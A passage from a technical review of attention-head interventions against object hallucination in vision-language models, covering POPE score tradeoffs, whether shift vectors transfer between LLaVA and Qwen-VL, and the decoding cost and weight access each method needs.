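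| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.3 / 85.3 | 89.9 / 88.9 | 5.7 / 3.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.2 / 84.8 | 89.7 / 87.7 | 6.6 / 2.9 |

Accuracy rose by about the same amount in every model, but F1 rose less in the three newer ones, which suggests that they became more inclined to answer no. Based on the two scores, Qwen2.5-VL-32B correctly answered yes for an estimated 91% of present objects before the intervention and 81% after it. It wrongly answered yes for an estimated 23% of absent objects before and 1% after.

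Hallucination fell substantially, but the model also became more cautious. These figures do not support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the method involves no such tradeoff, which they base on the rise in both scores.

There are also reasons to doubt the paper's scores. The F1 of 87.7% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B is too low for its accuracy of 89.7%, which requires an F1 of about 88.6% or more on POPE's balanced questions. Some of the paper's other POPE scores have the same problem. The scores for the unmodified Qwen models may also be unusually low. Deng and colleagues measured a POPE score of 89.0 for Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer but far smaller model, before any intervention. If the true baseline for Qwen2.5-VL-32B is similar, little of its reported gain comes from the intervention.

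The paper's caption results cover only LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, both from 2023, so they do not show how well the method works for captioning with newer models.

Each new model also needs its own settings. On POPE's popular split, Cheng and colleagues changed layers 8 through 19 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 10 through 24 in Qwen-VL-Chat, and 9 through 17 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

As newer models rely less on language habits, a larger share of their remaining errors may be ones that such methods cannot fix. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a pink banana. If the model's representation of the picture already suggests a yellow banana, and its language habits do too, the image and text parts of a head support the same wrong answer. Weakening the text part cannot supply the missing evidence that the banana is pink. They do not measure how common such errors are.

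### Can shift vectors from one model work in another?

Applying LLaVA-1.5's shift vectors to Qwen-VL raised its F1 on GQA by 4.62 points. Chen, Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of a universal direction, but for that to be true, the two models' heads would have to correspond.

A head's number has no meaning of its own. A layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so swapping heads 3 and 17, along with their slices of the output matrix, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The same is true of the 128 numbers in a head's output. For any invertible matrix $R$,

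$$o_hW_O^{(h)}=(o_hR)\,(R^{-1}W_O^{(h)})$$

One model could therefore store $o_h$ and another $o_hR$, and the two heads would function identically. But a vector that means "the image is clear" in the first model could mean something else in the second.

Attention heads correspond between two models when one was built from the other, as LLaVA-1.5-7B was from Vicuna-7B. But Qwen-VL was built from Qwen-7B, so head 5 in its layer 18 is no more related to head 5 in LLaVA's layer 18 than to any other head in that layer.

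The types of error that changed also cast doubt on the transfer. The next table gives averages over the three GQA splits, calculated from the transfer experiment's accuracy and F1.

| Qwen-VL on GQA | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, sampled answers | 71% | 16% |
| With LLaVA's vectors | 74% | 10% |
| With Qwen-VL's own vectors | 81% | 14% |

Qwen-VL's own vectors mainly made it confirm more of the objects that were present. LLaVA's vectors did this much less, and most of their benefit came from fewer false yes answers, so the two sets seem to have different effects. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding could also explain a modest drop in both kinds of error. VCD, a decoding method that needs no shift vectors, reached a higher F1 than the transferred vectors on all three splits.

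Researchers could test whether LLaVA's heads correspond to Qwen-VL's by shuffling LLaVA's vectors among the heads of each layer before adding them to Qwen-VL. If the gain stayed the same, it would not depend on matching heads. A more promising way to transfer vectors would be to show both models the same pictures, pair the heads that respond alike, and fit a matrix that converts one head's outputs into the other's.

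*Intervene-All-Paths* (Qian et al.) found that head rankings depend on the type of question, so heads chosen for one task may not work for another, even in the same model. Someone who selects heads with POPE questions should therefore test them separately on captions.

### How much slower is the model?

The timings below are relative to the unmodified model in the same paper. Hardware and software differ between papers, so small differences between rows mean little.

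| Method | Relative decoding time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| ICT | 1.0 | Chen, Zhang and colleagues |
| AD-HH | About 1 | Yang and colleagues |
| Causal Route Gating | 2.3 | Cheng and colleagues |
| VCD | 2.0 to 2.4 | Both Chen, Zhang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues |
| OPERA | 3.4 to 7.1 | Both Chen, Zhang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues |

ICT took 1,486 milliseconds to generate 80 tokens, compared with 1,440 for unmodified LLaVA-1.5. VCD took 3,078 and OPERA 5,717. The ICT paper reports that OPERA is 3.6 times slower at this length, but its timings give a slowdown of 4.0 times.

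Even ICT's small overhead is avoidable. The shifts never change, so their total contribution to a layer is a constant:

$$\sum_h (o_h+\beta v_h)W_O^{(h)}=\sum_h o_hW_O^{(h)}+b,\qquad b=\beta\sum_h v_hW_O^{(h)}$$

An engineer could compute $b$ once and store it with the model's weights.

**AD-HH** needs only one pass through the model per token, but it must read and change the attention weights. It therefore cannot use FlashAttention, a faster method that computes a head's output in blocks without storing all the weights. Yang and colleagues measured similar times for AD-HH with ordinary attention and greedy decoding with FlashAttention, but their captions had at most 128 tokens. FlashAttention saves more time on long sequences, so the difference could grow with high-resolution images, which produce more tokens.

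This restriction may be less serious than it sounds, because AD-HH changes only 20 heads, and only while the model is generating text. Custom software could calculate the attention weights explicitly for those heads and use FlashAttention for the other heads and for the initial processing of the image and request.

**Causal Route Gating** took 139 milliseconds per token in LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 61 for the unmodified model. At the average caption lengths in its main experiment, a caption would take about 14 seconds instead of 6. Most of the extra time comes from a second pass through the model, because the method must choose the heads first and then repeat the step with their text parts damped. The two passes together take 115 milliseconds, and computing the gradient needed for each token takes 9.

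Cheng and colleagues measured both versions with standard attention. An unmodified model with FlashAttention might be faster, which would make the relative slowdown larger. Peak memory use barely rose, from 14,945 to 14,950 megabytes, because the program discards the data for each gradient after the step. OPERA needed about 50% more memory than the unmodified model.

Intervening only at object words would save most of the extra time, but Cheng and colleagues tested this using the benchmark's list of objects. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which objects a model might invent.

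**VIB-Probe** repeats only the risky decoding steps. If half of all steps were risky, the model would need about 1.5 passes per token, plus the time to run the detector. The gradient should take little computation because the detector is small.

**Fine-tuning** adds no running time, and the resulting model works with FlashAttention, so Yang and colleagues offer it as a solution to AD-HH's main limitation. An adapter like Sandhu and colleagues' also adds no running time once an engineer has added its correction to the original weights. Their penalty on object words does add running time, because the program must read the attention of 32 heads at every step.

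### The cost of finding the heads

These timings exclude the head ranking that AD-HH and its fine-tuning counterpart, TF-HH, both depend on. The ranking is made by removing every head in turn, so the computation grows with both the number of heads and the size of the model. LLaVA-1.6-34B has 3.3 times as many heads as LLaVA-1.5-7B and nearly five times as many parameters, so ranking its heads on the same number of captions would take roughly 16 times as much computation.

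Developers run this step once per model, so the compute it takes matters little if the model then answers millions of requests. For someone who changes models often, Causal Route Gating may take less compute overall despite its slow decoding, because it doesn't require ranking heads in advance. The user must still search for suitable layers and the number of heads to use.

### Access to the model

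All these methods require access to the model's weights or internal computations. Outsiders can apply them to open-weight models they run themselves, but not to closed models available only through a company's interface. The company itself could use any of these methods on its own model.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a version for closed models might work by slightly changing the image or text and seeing how the answer changes. This could help detect answers that depend too little on the image, but it would not identify the heads responsible or let anyone change them.
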